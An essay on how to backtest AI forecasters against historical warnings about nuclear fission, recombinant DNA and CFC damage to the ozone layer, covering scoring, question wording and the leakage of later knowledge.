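The patent Szilard applied for in 1934 contains other mistakes. In one of its schemes, carbon and beryllium alternately absorb and release two kinds of neutrons, one twice as heavy as the ordinary neutron. Nobody had shown that the heavier kind existed, and this chain would not have multiplied, because each step released only one particle. An early draft came closer, describing a chain of ordinary neutrons and mentioning uranium and thorium. But Szilard named those two because they emit alpha particles, and he later said he'd had no idea that uranium could split in two. The patent offered no workable reactor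 or bomb, and physicists who doubted it at the time had good reason.

Szilard judged the danger much better. According to Weart's *Scientists with a secret*, he warned the British government of a small but real chance of making explosives many thousands of times more powerful than ordinary bombs. He also assigned his patent to the Admiralty to keep it secret.

Nobody else could have read Szilard's idea in 1933, but others probably came close to it. The Russian physicist Lev Landau reportedly said in 1934 that all anyone needed was a reaction that neutrons would start and that would release more neutrons. John Dunning of Columbia University wrote in his notebook in January 1939 that he had been considering such a reaction since 1932–35. These accounts suggest that a careful reader could have had the idea too. The discovery of the neutron had removed one large obstacle, but no suitable element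 was known, so a forecast of about 5% seems reasonable.

### Marking a warning that is partly wrong

Suppose a forecaster in late 1933 gave Szilard's answer, including the beryllium. A judge who had to choose between right and wrong would have difficulty, so it is better to mark each part separately:

| Part of the warning | Correct? |
|---|---|
| Nuclei hold about a million times as much energy as chemical fuels | Yes |
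| Neutrons can reach nuclei where charged particles fail | Yes |
| A reaction that releases more neutrons than it absorbs will multiply | Yes |
| Beryllium may be the right element | No |
| A heavy nucleus may split into two large pieces | Missing |

The first three parts deserve most of the credit, because they were enough to act on. Szilard wanted to test all 92 known elements and estimated the cost at about £2,000. He asked the chemist Chaim Weizmann for help, but Weizmann could not raise the money. The survey would have included uranium and looked for the extra neutrons that fission releases. A funder could therefore have benefited from the warning even though it named the wrong element.

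The probability should be assessed separately. If a forecaster gave 40% because it was nearly sure that beryllium was unstable, an error in a table of masses would improve its score. To guard against this, testers could ask beforehand how the forecast would change if beryllium proved stable. A drop from 40% to 5% would show that the forecast relied on the error, while a drop from 6% to 5% would show that it rested mostly on better reasons.

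### December 1938

A forecast set five years later could be about bombarding heavy elements with neutrons. In 1934 Enrico Fermi's group in Rome fired neutrons at uranium and found several new kinds of radioactivity. Most of it came from pieces of split uranium nuclei, but Fermi concluded that he had made elements heavier than uranium, and almost everyone agreed.

The German chemist Ida Noddack objected almost immediately that Fermi had not ruled out that the nucleus was breaking into several large pieces. Pearson (2015), in *On the belated discovery of fission*, gives several likely reasons why physicists ignored her. She had published in a journal that few of them read, and she and her husband had damaged their reputation by wrongly claiming to have discovered another element. Such a split also seemed impossible under the best theory. Nobody had seen a neutron knock anything bigger than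 an alpha particle out of a nucleus, and by the standard calculation a split into equal halves was $10^{-453}$ times as likely as the release of an alpha particle. The calculation assumed that the neutron struck one part of the nucleus and left the rest undisturbed. In 1936 Niels Bohr proposed instead that a captured neutron shares its energy with the whole nucleus, but he did not predict fission.

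By then, published measurements and theory also implied that splitting uranium would release about 200 million electron volts and some free neutrons. In his 1935 Nobel lecture, Frédéric Joliot-Curie had spoken of explosive nuclear chain reactions. A forecaster that combined Noddack's suggestion, the nuclear masses and Joliot-Curie's remark could have described the danger quite accurately before the discovery. A machine that reads everything might do better than specialists at this task. Szilard never saw Noddack's paper, and Pearson thinks he would have pursued it if he had.

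Another clue came from Berlin, where by 1937 researchers had found at least nine kinds of radioactivity in bombarded uranium and needed increasingly strained assumptions to explain them. A further one came in 1938, when Irène Joliot-Curie and Pavel Savić found a product that behaved like lanthanum, an element far lighter than uranium. Meitner and Frisch explained afterwards, in *Disintegration of Uranium by Neutrons* (1939), that everyone had assumed the products must be close to uranium in atomic number.

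Most experts had become less hopeful of releasing atomic energy. Bohr said in 1936 that the more physicists learned about nuclear reactions, the more remote the goal seemed. Szilard had almost lost confidence too. On 21 December 1938, after his experiments had ruled out another element, indium, he wrote to the Admiralty to withdraw his patent. Hahn and Strassmann submitted their paper the next day.

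Hahn and Strassmann's paper appeared on 6 January 1939, so a forecaster reading the open literature at the end of December could not have seen it. A forecast of about 4% was reasonable then, slightly lower than in 1933. A forecaster that took seriously Noddack's suggestion that uranium nuclei might split could have gone to 10%, but not much higher, because uranium might split without sustaining a chain reaction, and a chain reaction might not produce a weapon.

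Two of Fermi's collaborators later suggested that fission could have been discovered in 1935. Fermi's group had run an experiment that could have revealed the large pulses from fission, but wrapped the uranium in aluminium foil, which blocked them. Other groups apparently saw the pulses and blamed their electronics. A forecaster that gave the discovery a substantial probability in 1934 would have looked wrong for the next four years, partly because the foil hid the pulses.

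### January to June 1939

The answer now changed within weeks. Lise Meitner and her nephew Otto Frisch worked out over Christmas how a nucleus could split, and Frisch detected the energetic fragments on 13 January. Bohr and Fermi reported the discovery at a conference in Washington on 26 January. At Berkeley, Robert Oppenheimer first argued that fission was impossible. A few hours later he saw the evidence on an oscilloscope, and he was soon talking about using fission for power and bombs.

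Others were slower. Frisch thought that if uranium could sustain a chain reaction, natural deposits of it would not exist. Rutherford had reassured a friend in 1922 with a similar argument, that if atoms could be made to disintegrate in this way, it should have happened long ago "on this ancient planet". The argument shows that ordinary ore does not explode, but it does not cover materials that people purify and arrange in ways that nature does not.

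Around the end of January, Szilard wanted to keep fission research secret, and his colleague Isidor Rabi raised this with Fermi. According to Szilard, Fermi responded "Nuts!" When they asked him why, Fermi said there was only a remote possibility that fission released neutrons and could lead to a chain reaction. Rabi asked what he meant by remote, and Fermi said 10%. Rabi replied that 10% was not remote if it meant they might die of it.

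Fermi made this judgment more than five years after Szilard had the idea in 1933, when fission had already been discovered. *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, an essay on anticipating new technologies, tells the story directly after Szilard's idea, as though Fermi were judging it at the time. A backtest that repeated this mistake would use the wrong literature. The essay also asks what physical argument Fermi could have had. According to Weart, Fermi thought a splitting nucleus was unlikely to release enough neutrons.

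Fermi's 10% estimate was probably too low, given the spare neutrons implied by the published masses. But as Rabi pointed out, it was high enough to justify precautions, so a forecast that scores badly can still give a funder enough reason to act.

*Science News Letter* seems to have published the first article connecting fission with explosives, on 11 February, and advised readers to discount claims that the world might be "blown to bits". In March, groups at Columbia University and in Paris found that fission releases neutrons. The Columbia group estimated about two per fission, which made a chain reaction look barely possible. On 22 April the Paris group published an estimate of 3.5, which caused the most alarm but was too high; the true value is about 2.5. Within days, scientists in Germany wrote to their government about the French result, and British ministers were trying to obtain uranium.

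By mid-1939, a forecaster could read about the danger of splitting uranium in a newspaper. In June the German physicist Siegfried Flügge published a paper predicting an extremely violent explosion. A *New York Times* reporter wrote that a tiny amount of uranium-235 would blow a hole 100 miles wide. Uranium-235 is the rare form, less than 1% of natural uranium, that Bohr had identified as the kind split by slow neutrons.

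The forecaster would still need judgement, because many experts doubted that a bomb was practical. Uranium-235 is chemically identical to the common form of uranium, so separating enough of it seemed hopeless. Bohr said in April that making a bomb would take the entire efforts of a country. George Thomson in London thought a power source had an even chance and an explosive was far less likely. The French group also doubted that anyone would build a bomb for many years, if ever. Weart points out that the group was right about the bomb it had in mind, which would have used tons of natural uranium.

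### What would have been reasonable at each date

The probabilities for different dates are easier to compare when each is split into the same parts. The numbers below are rough judgements, and hindsight may have made some of them too high.

| Test date | Physicists find a suitable reaction | It can sustain itself | Someone can make a weapon within fifteen years | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
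| End of 1930 | 0.10 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.015 |
| Late 1933 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.05 |
| December 1938 | 0.20 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.04 |
| End of January 1939 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.20 |
| Mid-1939 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.32 |

Only the first number changes between December and January, and that makes the total five times as large. Whether the atomic bomb was foreseeable "in the late 1930s" is therefore at least two different questions, so testers need to know a vintage model's cutoff to the month.

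The last factor depends mostly on governments. The American project eventually cost two billion dollars, and a country at peace might not have spent that much. A forecaster in 1933 could not have known from physics alone that a world war would begin within six years.

Testers should also consider these numbers when they interpret a score. The means existed by 1945, so the outcome is 1 at every date. A forecast of 0.015 at the end of 1930 would be sensible, but its squared error would be 0.97, close to the worst possible. A forecast of 0.9 would have a squared error of only 0.01, but nothing in the literature of 1930 justified such confidence, so testers should suspect a leak. In mid-1939, a forecast of 0.9 would still be overconfident but much less suspicious.

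How the forecaster's answers change between dates may be more informative than any single answer. A good forecaster should barely change its estimate of the hazard in response to the newspaper excitement of 1932 and 1933, raise it sharply in January 1939, and raise it again when the neutron counts appear. A forecaster that uses knowledge of Hiroshima might be nearly as confident in 1933 as in 1939.

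### What secrecy removed

The neutron counts almost stayed secret. In the spring of 1939 Szilard and his friends persuaded physicists in America and Britain to withhold results on fission, but the French group refused. One of their several reasons was a mistaken belief that a news service had already announced the main result. The service had mistaken a different, harmless effect for that result. If the French group had agreed, a reader in mid-1939 would have had much less evidence that a chain reaction was possible.

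Publication of fission research stopped in France, Germany and Britain after the war began in September 1939. In the United States it continued until the summer of 1940, when the physicist Gregory Breit arranged, without government involvement, for journals to send him fission papers before printing them.

By then the most important results were missing from the journals. In the spring of 1940 Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, both refugees working in Birmingham, calculated that a bomb would need only a few kilograms of uranium-235 instead of tons. Their memorandum revived a British programme that had been close to ending. Peierls had published a related calculation in 1939 only because he thought nobody was likely to separate enough uranium-235. A government with the memorandum might have raised the table's probability of a weapon from 0.4 to 0.7, while someone reading only the journals would have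 had no reason to change it.

American physicists withheld other results that year, including a measurement showing that carbon absorbs very few neutrons. German scientists measured this incorrectly and gave up on carbon for their reactors, so Weart thinks publishing the American measurement might have changed the course of the war.

A forecaster could have treated the decline in published physics research as a warning of a bomb, but only a weak one, because secrecy also covered radar and other war work. American physicists noticed that German articles on fission were becoming scarce, and TIME reported during the war that the *Physical Review* had gone from two issues a month to one because secrecy left so little new research to publish.

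Secrecy can also make the date on a document misleading. Breit expected the withheld papers to appear later with their original dates, and Szilard applied for his patent in 1934, but it became public only in 1949. In a test limited to the open literature, these documents should count only from the date they became public.

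## Recombinant DNA: how to mark a warning when the harm did not come

Recombinant DNA is DNA made by joining pieces from different organisms. In the early 1970s some of the people developing the method warned that it might create dangerous new microbes, and biologists around the world put off certain experiments while they considered the risk. As far as anyone knows, no such microbe has caused an outbreak. Testers must therefore decide whether to mark an AI's warning about recombinant DNA as correct, a decision they don't face with fission, where the hazard is known to have been real.

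### What the scientists feared

Many bacteria carry plasmids, which are small loops of DNA separate from the main chromosome. The same enzyme can cut open a plasmid and cut up DNA from another organism, such as a frog. When a scientist mixes the two, some plasmids close up again with a piece of frog DNA inside. The scientist puts these plasmids into bacteria, which copy them every time they divide. Talbot explains in *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research* that the added piece usually makes up less than a thousandth of the bacterium's DNA.

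The bacterium was usually *Escherichia coli* (*E. coli*), which also lives in the human gut and can pass genes to other bacteria. In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues (1974) asked scientists to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new genes for making toxins or resisting antibiotics. The other would put DNA from animal viruses, including tumour viruses, into plasmids or other viruses that copy themselves. Bacteria might then spread this DNA among people and raise the rate of cancer. Berg and colleagues also advised caution with ordinary animal DNA, because much of it contains sequences that also occur in tumour viruses.

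### From one cancelled experiment to a worldwide pause

The alarm began with a project by Janet Mertz, a student who joined Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford in December 1970. She planned to grow genes from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, inside *E. coli*, and described the plan at a summer course in 1971. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) reports that the course's teacher, Robert Pollack, insisted that she stop, and that he contacted Berg. Berg saw no real danger at first, but he suspended the work that winter. In 1972 Mertz found a much easier way to join DNA and used it to make plasmids containing SV40. When someone at a conference asked whether she had put them into *E. coli*, she said she had destroyed them in a steriliser.

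In June 1973 Herbert Boyer told a conference that he and Stanley Cohen had joined two plasmids and grown the result in *E. coli*. The participants voted to alert the National Academy of Sciences. Singer and Soll (1973), who chaired the meeting, wrote to the academy's president that some of the new molecules "are potentially hazardous". In the version they published in *Science*, which Yi quotes, they wrote only that the molecules "may prove hazardous". They gave no probability in either version.

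The academy asked Berg to lead a committee, which called for the pause in a public letter in July 1974. Scientists everywhere observed it, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. The pause probably changed what some of them did. Time's 1977 article *Doomsday* reports that some of the scientists who had been requesting plasmids wanted to do the tumour-virus experiment that Berg had given up.

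In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide whether the pause should end. The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) recommended that most of the work resume, with precautions matched to the estimated risk. These included sealed cabinets, air locks, and weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside a laboratory. It recommended continuing to defer a few experiments, such as those with toxin genes or DNA from highly dangerous microbes. Berg and colleagues also acknowledged that many of the hazards might prove less serious or less likely than they then suspected.

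The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned these ideas into binding rules for its grant holders in 1976. The rules set four levels of physical containment, from P1, an ordinary hospital laboratory, to P4, where scientists worked through gloves built into airtight cabinets. In December 1978 the NIH lowered the required level for most experiments and exempted some entirely. It then changed the rules about every three months, mostly to relax them further.

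### Testing the danger

The Berg committee had asked the NIH for experiments to measure the hazards. Some of the first tested K-12, the laboratory strain of *E. coli* that most researchers used. Volunteers swallowed it, and it usually died out within days, although it could sometimes pass genes to bacteria already in the gut. At a workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in June 1977, experts agreed that K-12 was harmless and that adding recombinant DNA could not make it cause disease.

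The NIH also planned "worst case" tests with animal tumour viruses in a P4 laboratory, as Time reported that year. Malcolm Martin, Wallace Rowe and their colleagues published the best-known results in 1979. They chose polyoma, a virus that infects mice very easily and can cause tumours in newborn rodents. Infected mice make antibodies, so a blood test can detect infection even in a mouse that looks healthy.

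The researchers put the virus's complete DNA into plasmids and the plasmids into a weakened form of K-12. They fed the live bacteria to some mice and injected them into others, and none of the mice became infected. The viral DNA did infect mice when the researchers cut it back out of the plasmids and injected it, which showed that it still worked. Injected DNA containing two copies of the viral genome in a row could also infect mice, though far less easily than the virus itself.

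These results showed that putting a tumour virus's DNA into K-12 was very unlikely to make the virus spread more easily. But the experiments tested only one virus and one weakened bacterium, and did not include toxin genes or bacteria that already cause disease. A blood test for infection would also miss a single viral gene that slowly caused cancer without producing any virus. If none of 100 animals becomes infected, the true infection rate could still be as high as about 3%. Experimenters can partly make up for this by giving each animal a much larger dose than an accident would deliver.

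These experiments alone did not end the controversy. The NIH first proposed a formal programme of risk assessment in April 1979, almost five years after the Berg committee had asked for one and four months after the first major relaxation of the rules. That relaxation therefore rested largely on expert judgement and the lack of accidents.

### Three ways to mark the same warning

Suppose a forecaster with the literature of early 1974 raised the same concerns as the Berg committee that July. Testers could mark the warning as wrong, as sensible but about something unlikely, or as right about a danger that precautions prevented. In *The Asilomar Conference*, Grace (2015) asks separately whether the scientists' own predictions were correct, whether they were reasonable given what people knew, and whether acting on them helped.

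Much of the evidence that the alarm was wrong comes from the people who raised it. Berg and Singer (1995), in *The recombinant DNA controversy*, wrote that the overwhelming judgement was now that those who had seen no risk were right. By then, scientists had done millions of experiments without a documented hazard to public health. They had also learned that genes move between species in nature, so the technique was less novel than it had seemed. Imperiale and Casadevall (2025), in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*, agree that the fears appear to have been "greatly overstated", though they call the NIH rules a success.

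The same record is also consistent with a low probability of harm. A forecast of 2% for a serious outbreak would have a squared error of 0.0004, compared with 0.01 for a forecast of 10% and 0.36 for one of 60%. The outcome therefore counts heavily against a confident warning, but it hardly shows whether 2% or 10% was the better forecast. The Berg committee gave no number and described its concern as based on "potential rather than demonstrated risk". Berg distinguished a reasonable warning from a correct one. Distillations, a history magazine, reports that when he was asked on television in 1977 whether he regretted speaking out, he answered that it had been right "in that time and place", but that he did not know what he would do if he had to decide again.

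It is harder to tell whether precautions prevented an accident. They were clearly needed in at least one sense, because microbes could get from the bench into people. Around the time of a first, smaller Asilomar conference in 1973, Berg had his laboratory's staff tested for antibodies against SV40, and according to Yi every one of them had been exposed to the virus. Nobody reported an illness, so the virus apparently did no harm.

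A rough calculation shows why a lack of accidents under strict rules proves little. Suppose testers start with a 20% chance that the technique is dangerous. If it is, suppose it causes visible harm within ten years with a probability of 0.1 under strict precautions and 0.9 without them. After ten years under strict precautions with no harm, the chance that the technique is dangerous is still

$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.9}{0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.8} \approx 0.18$$

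Ten years without precautions and without harm would lower it to about 2%. The best evidence against the danger therefore comes from the years after the NIH relaxed its rules. By 1995 most recombinant DNA experiments were unregulated and some high schools taught them, with no known harm. This makes it implausible that only the precautions of the 1970s had prevented a disaster from ordinary experiments with E. coli K-12.

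But the NIH lifted its restrictions on the experiments that it judged safest. It still requires special approval for some others, such as those that would make a dangerous microbe resistant to a drug that doctors need to treat it. Nobody has a long record of doing such experiments without precautions, so testers can't say that a warning about them was wrong. Scoring the Berg committee's warning separately for each type of experiment would be fairer. The part about ordinary animal DNA in K-12 was a false alarm, or at best a reasonable warning about something unlikely. Testers should leave the part about dangerous microbes out of the total instead of counting it as a false alarm.

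### Wording the question

An accurate forecaster will allow for the precautions that people are likely to take in response to a warning, which can make its answer misleading. If $H$ is an outbreak and $C$ means that laboratories take strict precautions, then

$$P(H) = P(C)\,P(H \mid C) + P(\text{not } C)\,P(H \mid \text{not } C)$$

Suppose the forecaster puts the probability of precautions at 0.9, and the probability of an outbreak at 0.002 with precautions and 0.05 without them. Its overall probability of an outbreak is then about 0.007. A funder who saw only this number might decide that precautions were unnecessary, although the forecaster expected them to make an outbreak 25 times less likely.

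Testers can avoid this with conditional questions, which ask what would happen if some condition held. They should ask for the probability of harm with precautions and without them, and record both. But history settles a conditional question only if the condition came true. Otherwise testers have to cancel it, and they may have to cancel the questions they care about most.

Each of the following questions could have been asked in July 1974, but each has a weakness:

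| Question | Answer | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Will recombinant microbes cause an outbreak by 1994? | No | Mixes the danger with the effect of precautions |
| Would they cause one if laboratories took only ordinary precautions? | Apparently not for most experiments; unknown for the most dangerous | The NIH relaxed its rules first for the safest experiments |
| If mice eat weakened *E. coli* carrying polyoma DNA, will any become infected? | No | Covers one virus and one bacterium |
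| Will the NIH still regulate most of these experiments in 1994? | No | Measures what officials think of the danger |

The question about mice is probably the most useful, because researchers created the condition themselves and had an answer within a few years. A forecaster could answer dozens of similar questions about different microbes and genes. Animal experiments can't settle how likely a disaster is among people, but they would show whether the forecaster was right about the mechanisms behind its warnings.

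"Without precautions" also needs a definition, because some scientists broke the rules. Yi mentions a breach at the University of California, San Francisco, during the race to clone the insulin gene. A question that assumed full compliance would have been inaccurate. Testers could define precautions as what the rules required, but they should then expect some laboratories to fall short.

A test of these forecasts also needs a definition of harm. At the first Asilomar conference, Francis Black of Yale said that even five or ten deaths might be acceptable given the lives that cancer research would save. Berg thought that going ahead without a serious effort to define the hazards would be like playing Russian roulette. A question about "serious harm" could have opposite answers depending on which of them defined the term.

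### Could anyone have foreseen that it was safe?

A forecaster deserves credit here for seeing reasons for reassurance as well as alarm. Some of the reassuring reasons were available in 1974. Bacteriologists knew that a microbe needs a whole set of specialised genes to cause disease and spread, and that dangerous microbes often become harmless after long growth in a laboratory. The microbiologist Bernard Davis argued from natural selection that new recombinant organisms should compete poorly with natural ones.

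Judging the risk required knowledge of viruses, gut bacteria and epidemics, and Grace thinks the scientists involved probably lacked some of it. An AI that had read all three literatures might have rated the danger as small, and lower than the Berg committee did. By contrast, wide reading could have exposed the danger of fission.

The literature would not have justified certainty, though. Berg and colleagues wrote in 1975 that scientists knew little about how long laboratory bacteria survived outside, and even less about how added DNA would affect this. Biologists also did not yet know how often genes move between species in nature. A reasonable forecast in mid-1974 seems to be perhaps a 3% chance of an outbreak by 1994 if laboratories took no special precautions, and well under a 1% chance of a large epidemic. Hindsight may have made these numbers too low. A good forecast would also have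 listed experiments that could change these estimates, and feeding K-12 to volunteers was an obvious one.

### Misuse, and when to close the case

The Berg committee warned about accidents, and Grace notes that the organisers of the 1975 Asilomar conference explicitly excluded military uses. The treaty that bans biological weapons came into force a month later. According to Imperiale and Casadevall, no state has been documented attacking another with a biological agent since then. David Baltimore, one of the organisers, still said four decades after the conference that natural organisms were more promising as weapons than artificial ones.

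The Soviet Union broke the Biological Weapons Convention with a large secret weapons programme, which used genetic engineering to make some bacteria resistant to antibiotics. Nobody is known to have died from those strains. If testers score danger instead of casualties, they should give credit to a forecaster that predicted such a programme, but not to one that predicted only laboratory accidents, which are a different mechanism. Testers should therefore ask about accidents and misuse separately and get a probability for each.

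A question about misuse has no obvious closing date, because someone could misuse the technique in 2040. At a meeting in February 2025 to mark fifty years since Asilomar, more than 300 people discussed biological weapons among other subjects, according to Rice Magazine's *A Scientific Reckoning Returns*. For accidents, the right closing date depends on how the harm would occur. A new gut infection would probably appear within a few years, but a cancer could take decades, so a test that closed in 1984 could have missed one. Testers should set a date for each kind of harm before they see any forecasts, and accept that later events won't change the score.

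Somebody must also judge what had happened by that date. Many of those who declared the alarm over had helped raise it. James Watson, who signed the 1974 letter, soon changed his mind. By early 1978 Berg had drafted a public statement calling the original fears exaggerated, and Nathans (1978), another signatory, wrote to him that he agreed with it and thought it timely. He also mentioned a new bill in Congress to regulate the research, so both men had a professional interest in whether the fears were judged exaggerated. However, their interest had been much the same in 1974, when they asked for limits on their own field. Specialists with less at stake reached a similar verdict. The Christian Science Monitor's *Promise and challenge of genetics* reports that Congress's Office of Technology Assessment found in 1981 that the early concerns were on the whole ill-founded, though the office did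 not call the techniques entirely free of risk.

Hurlbut (2025), in *Taking responsibility*, argues that Asilomar's lasting legacy was scientists regulating themselves, more than any particular rule. Scientists need not also judge whether their own warnings came true. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, asked for a six-month halt to the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT and appointed a review board that included a nurse, a social worker and a former mayor who sold heating oil. None of them knew anything about recombinant DNA. After more than 75 hours of testimony, the board recommended allowing the research under the NIH rules with a few additions. Scheffler (2025), in *Asilomar Goes Underground*, argues that such local rules helped the region's biotechnology industry operate. A similar panel could decide whether a warning came true, if the testers gave it a written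 standard, let it question specialists, and did not tell it what the forecaster had predicted.

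## CFCs and the ozone layer: what could be foreseen between 1930 and 1985

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are synthetic compounds of carbon, chlorine and fluorine. Manufacturers used them in refrigerators and spray cans because they don't burn, have low toxicity and hardly react with anything. In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, worked out that CFCs could destroy ozone, the form of oxygen that blocks the sun's most harmful ultraviolet light. One clue to this danger had been published in 1907.

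CFCs seem an ideal case for a forecaster that has read everything, because the relevant facts were spread across refrigeration engineering, laboratory chemistry and atmospheric physics, and few people read all three.

### How CFCs destroy ozone

Most ozone is in the stratosphere, between about 15 and 50 km up. Ultraviolet light there splits ordinary oxygen (O₂) into single atoms, which join other oxygen molecules to form ozone (O₃). Rowland (1995), in *Nobel Lecture in Chemistry*, explains how CFCs upset this process:

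1. Sunlight, rain or oxidation removes most gases from the lower atmosphere. None of these removes CFCs, which let the available sunlight pass through them, barely dissolve in water and do not oxidise.
2. Winds slowly carry the gases up to about 30 km, above most of the ozone.
3. Ultraviolet light that never reaches the ground breaks a chlorine atom off the CFC molecule.
4. The chlorine atom destroys ozone in a cycle of two reactions:

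$$\text{Cl} + \text{O}_3 \rightarrow \text{ClO} + \text{O}_2$$

$$\text{ClO} + \text{O} \rightarrow \text{Cl} + \text{O}_2$$

The first reaction turns an ozone molecule into ordinary oxygen. The second uses up an oxygen atom that could have formed new ozone, and releases the chlorine, which can then destroy more ozone. Other reactions sometimes interrupt the cycle, usually only temporarily. One chlorine atom can destroy about 100,000 ozone molecules.

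CFCs significantly deplete ozone only because each chlorine atom they release can destroy many ozone molecules. In the early 1970s industry was releasing about a million tonnes of CFCs a year, and the atmosphere holds roughly three billion tonnes of ozone. If each chlorine atom destroyed only one ozone molecule, a year's release would remove about 0.03% of the ozone, and sunlight would soon form enough new ozone to replace it.

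Molina and Rowland estimated that the two main CFCs would last 40 to 150 years in the atmosphere, so the gases would keep releasing chlorine and damaging the ozone layer for decades after production stopped.

### When each fact appeared

Stolarski, in *History of the study of atmospheric ozone*, traces the oldest fact to an experiment of 1907, which showed that chlorine gas greatly speeds up the breakdown of ozone under blue light. The others appeared over the next 67 years:

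| Fact | Date | Field |
|---|---|---|
| Chlorine speeds up the breakdown of ozone | 1907 | Laboratory chemistry |
| CFCs work as refrigerants | 1928 | Refrigeration |
| Sunlight both makes and destroys ozone high in the atmosphere | 1930 | Atmospheric physics |
| Chlorine and oxygen form a short-lived molecule, ClO | About 1950 | Laboratory chemistry |
| Traces of nitrogen oxides limit the amount of ozone | 1970–71 | Atmospheric chemistry |
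| CFCs have spread through the lower atmosphere | 1973 | Pollution measurement |
| Chlorine in the stratosphere would destroy ozone in a cycle | 1973–74 | Research on rockets and volcanoes |

Testers could ask the same question at each test date: "By 1990, could the manufacture and use of this product do serious harm across much of the world? How likely is that, and how would it happen?" They would need to ask it about many products, because a question about CFCs alone would give away the answer. The fifteen-year limit that suits fission would be too short here, since a test that started in 1930 would have ended forty years before anyone found the damage.

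### The end of 1930

In 1930, a well-read person could already have known a surprising amount about the relevant chemistry. Sydney Chapman had just published his theory of how sunlight makes and destroys ozone, and the chlorine experiment was 23 years old. Even the idea that one atom could drive a reaction many times was familiar. Porter (1996) explains in *Chlorine* that a single photon can set off a chain of reactions in a mixture of chlorine and hydrogen that consumes as many as a million chlorine molecules.

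But nobody had much reason to connect these facts with refrigerators. CFCs replaced ammonia, sulphur dioxide and methyl chloride, which were toxic or flammable, so the obvious tests were for toxicity and flammability, and CFCs passed both. Factories made only small quantities, for use inside sealed machines. Chapman's reactions seemed to explain the ozone layer well enough, so physicists weren't looking for anything else that might destroy it.

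In 1930, a forecast of even a 1% chance that CFCs would cause harm through ozone loss would have been hard to justify. If a model supposedly trained only on text from before then gave 20% and described the mechanism, testers should suspect that later text had leaked into its training data. The model talkie has a 1930 cutoff, which suits this test, but it is too weak for its failure to be strong evidence of what could be foreseen.

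### 1960

By 1960 chemists could study the reactions more directly. George Porter's group at Cambridge had observed ClO while shining bright flashes of light on chlorine and oxygen. But nobody knew of a source of chlorine in the stratosphere, so, as Porter recalls, the reactions of ClO seemed to have little relevance to the ozone layer "or to anything else for that ...".

Demand for CFCs was also growing by 10% a year, partly because of spray cans, which release the gas with each use. Rowland (2006), in *Stratospheric ozone depletion*, adds that atmospheric scientists had begun to suspect that Chapman's theory predicted too much ozone, perhaps twice the real amount. This gave them a reason to look for something else that removed ozone.

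A reader in 1960 could have asked where a gas goes if nothing near the ground destroys it. They could have reasoned that it would rise until ultraviolet light broke it apart and freed chlorine, and then connected the chlorine to the 1907 experiment. This reasoning would have been speculative, because nobody had measured CFCs in the atmosphere or shown that trace amounts of any gas could control the ozone layer. A forecast of 2 or 3% seems reasonable.

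The expert literature would have lowered a forecaster's estimate of the risk. At a symposium as late as 1969, the ozone specialist Hans-Ulrich Dütsch listed 17 reactions, involving only hydrogen and oxygen, as the "only reactions that are of importance under stratospheric conditions". A language model might well repeat such a list instead of checking it for omissions.

### Early 1974

Scientists soon supplied the missing ideas. In 1970 the Dutch scientist Paul Crutzen showed that small amounts of nitrogen oxides destroy ozone in a cycle much like chlorine's. A year later Harold Johnston showed that exhaust from a planned fleet of supersonic aircraft could add to this loss. Crutzen's career is some evidence that wide reading is valuable. According to the Lindau Nobel Laureate Meetings' *Research Profile* of him, he came to the subject around 1965, when he was assigned to help with a computer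 model of ozone and began studying the literature intensively.

James Lovelock, a British scientist, invented an instrument that could detect traces of CFCs. On a voyage from England to Antarctica in 1971, he found the same CFC in every air sample. The atmosphere held roughly as much of it as industry had ever made, which suggested that little or nothing was removing it. Yet when he published the measurements in 1973, he wrote that the gases posed "no conceivable hazard".

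A forecaster reading Lovelock's paper would have found strong evidence that CFCs accumulate, along with an assurance that they did not matter. Lawrence Hall of Science's *A Mystery Solved* attributes this assurance to the gases' stability, which made them seem harmless. *The Discovery of Global Warming* adds that Lovelock did not want to stir up environmentalists.

Richard Stolarski and Ralph Cicerone found the other half of the answer, the cycle in which chlorine destroys ozone, while studying exhaust from the planned space shuttle. They then turned to volcanoes as a larger source of chlorine. In 1972 they mentioned their work to Don Stedman, who had studied chlorine reactions in the laboratory. He replied, "Chlorine destroys ozone. Everybody knows that!" Another colleague asked why they bothered with the shuttle, which released so little chlorine. Stolarski answered that somebody might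 one day find a larger source.

Rowland heard about Lovelock's CFC measurements in 1972 and wondered what would eventually happen to the gas. Molina joined him in 1973 and chose this problem from several options. Neither had significant experience in atmospheric chemistry. They submitted their paper in January 1974 and published it in June. Others were close to the same finding. The European Space Agency's profile *The engineer and the ozone hole* reports that Crutzen was already looking for human sources of chlorine, such as pesticides, when he received Rowland and Molina's draft.

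A capable forecaster with the literature of January 1974 should have found the danger if asked about CFCs. A probability of 30 or 40% would have been sensible, because some unknown process might still have been removing the gases and nobody had yet measured any chlorine compound in the stratosphere. A forecaster that gave 1% would have missed a danger that two newcomers to the field identified within months.

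### Reading everything and knowing what to ask

In 1974, wide reading would therefore have been enough to foresee that CFCs could damage the ozone layer. It might have been enough in 1960, but almost certainly not in 1930. In both earlier years, a forecaster would also have needed a reason to ask about the upper atmosphere.

A machine has an advantage here because it can, with very little effort, examine where every industrial product ends up. But it would also find many possible links to harm that turn out not to be real. Suppose it examined 1,000 products and found ten conceivable routes to harm for each. A regulator with money to investigate only twenty of these 10,000 warnings would need the real danger to be ranked near the top.

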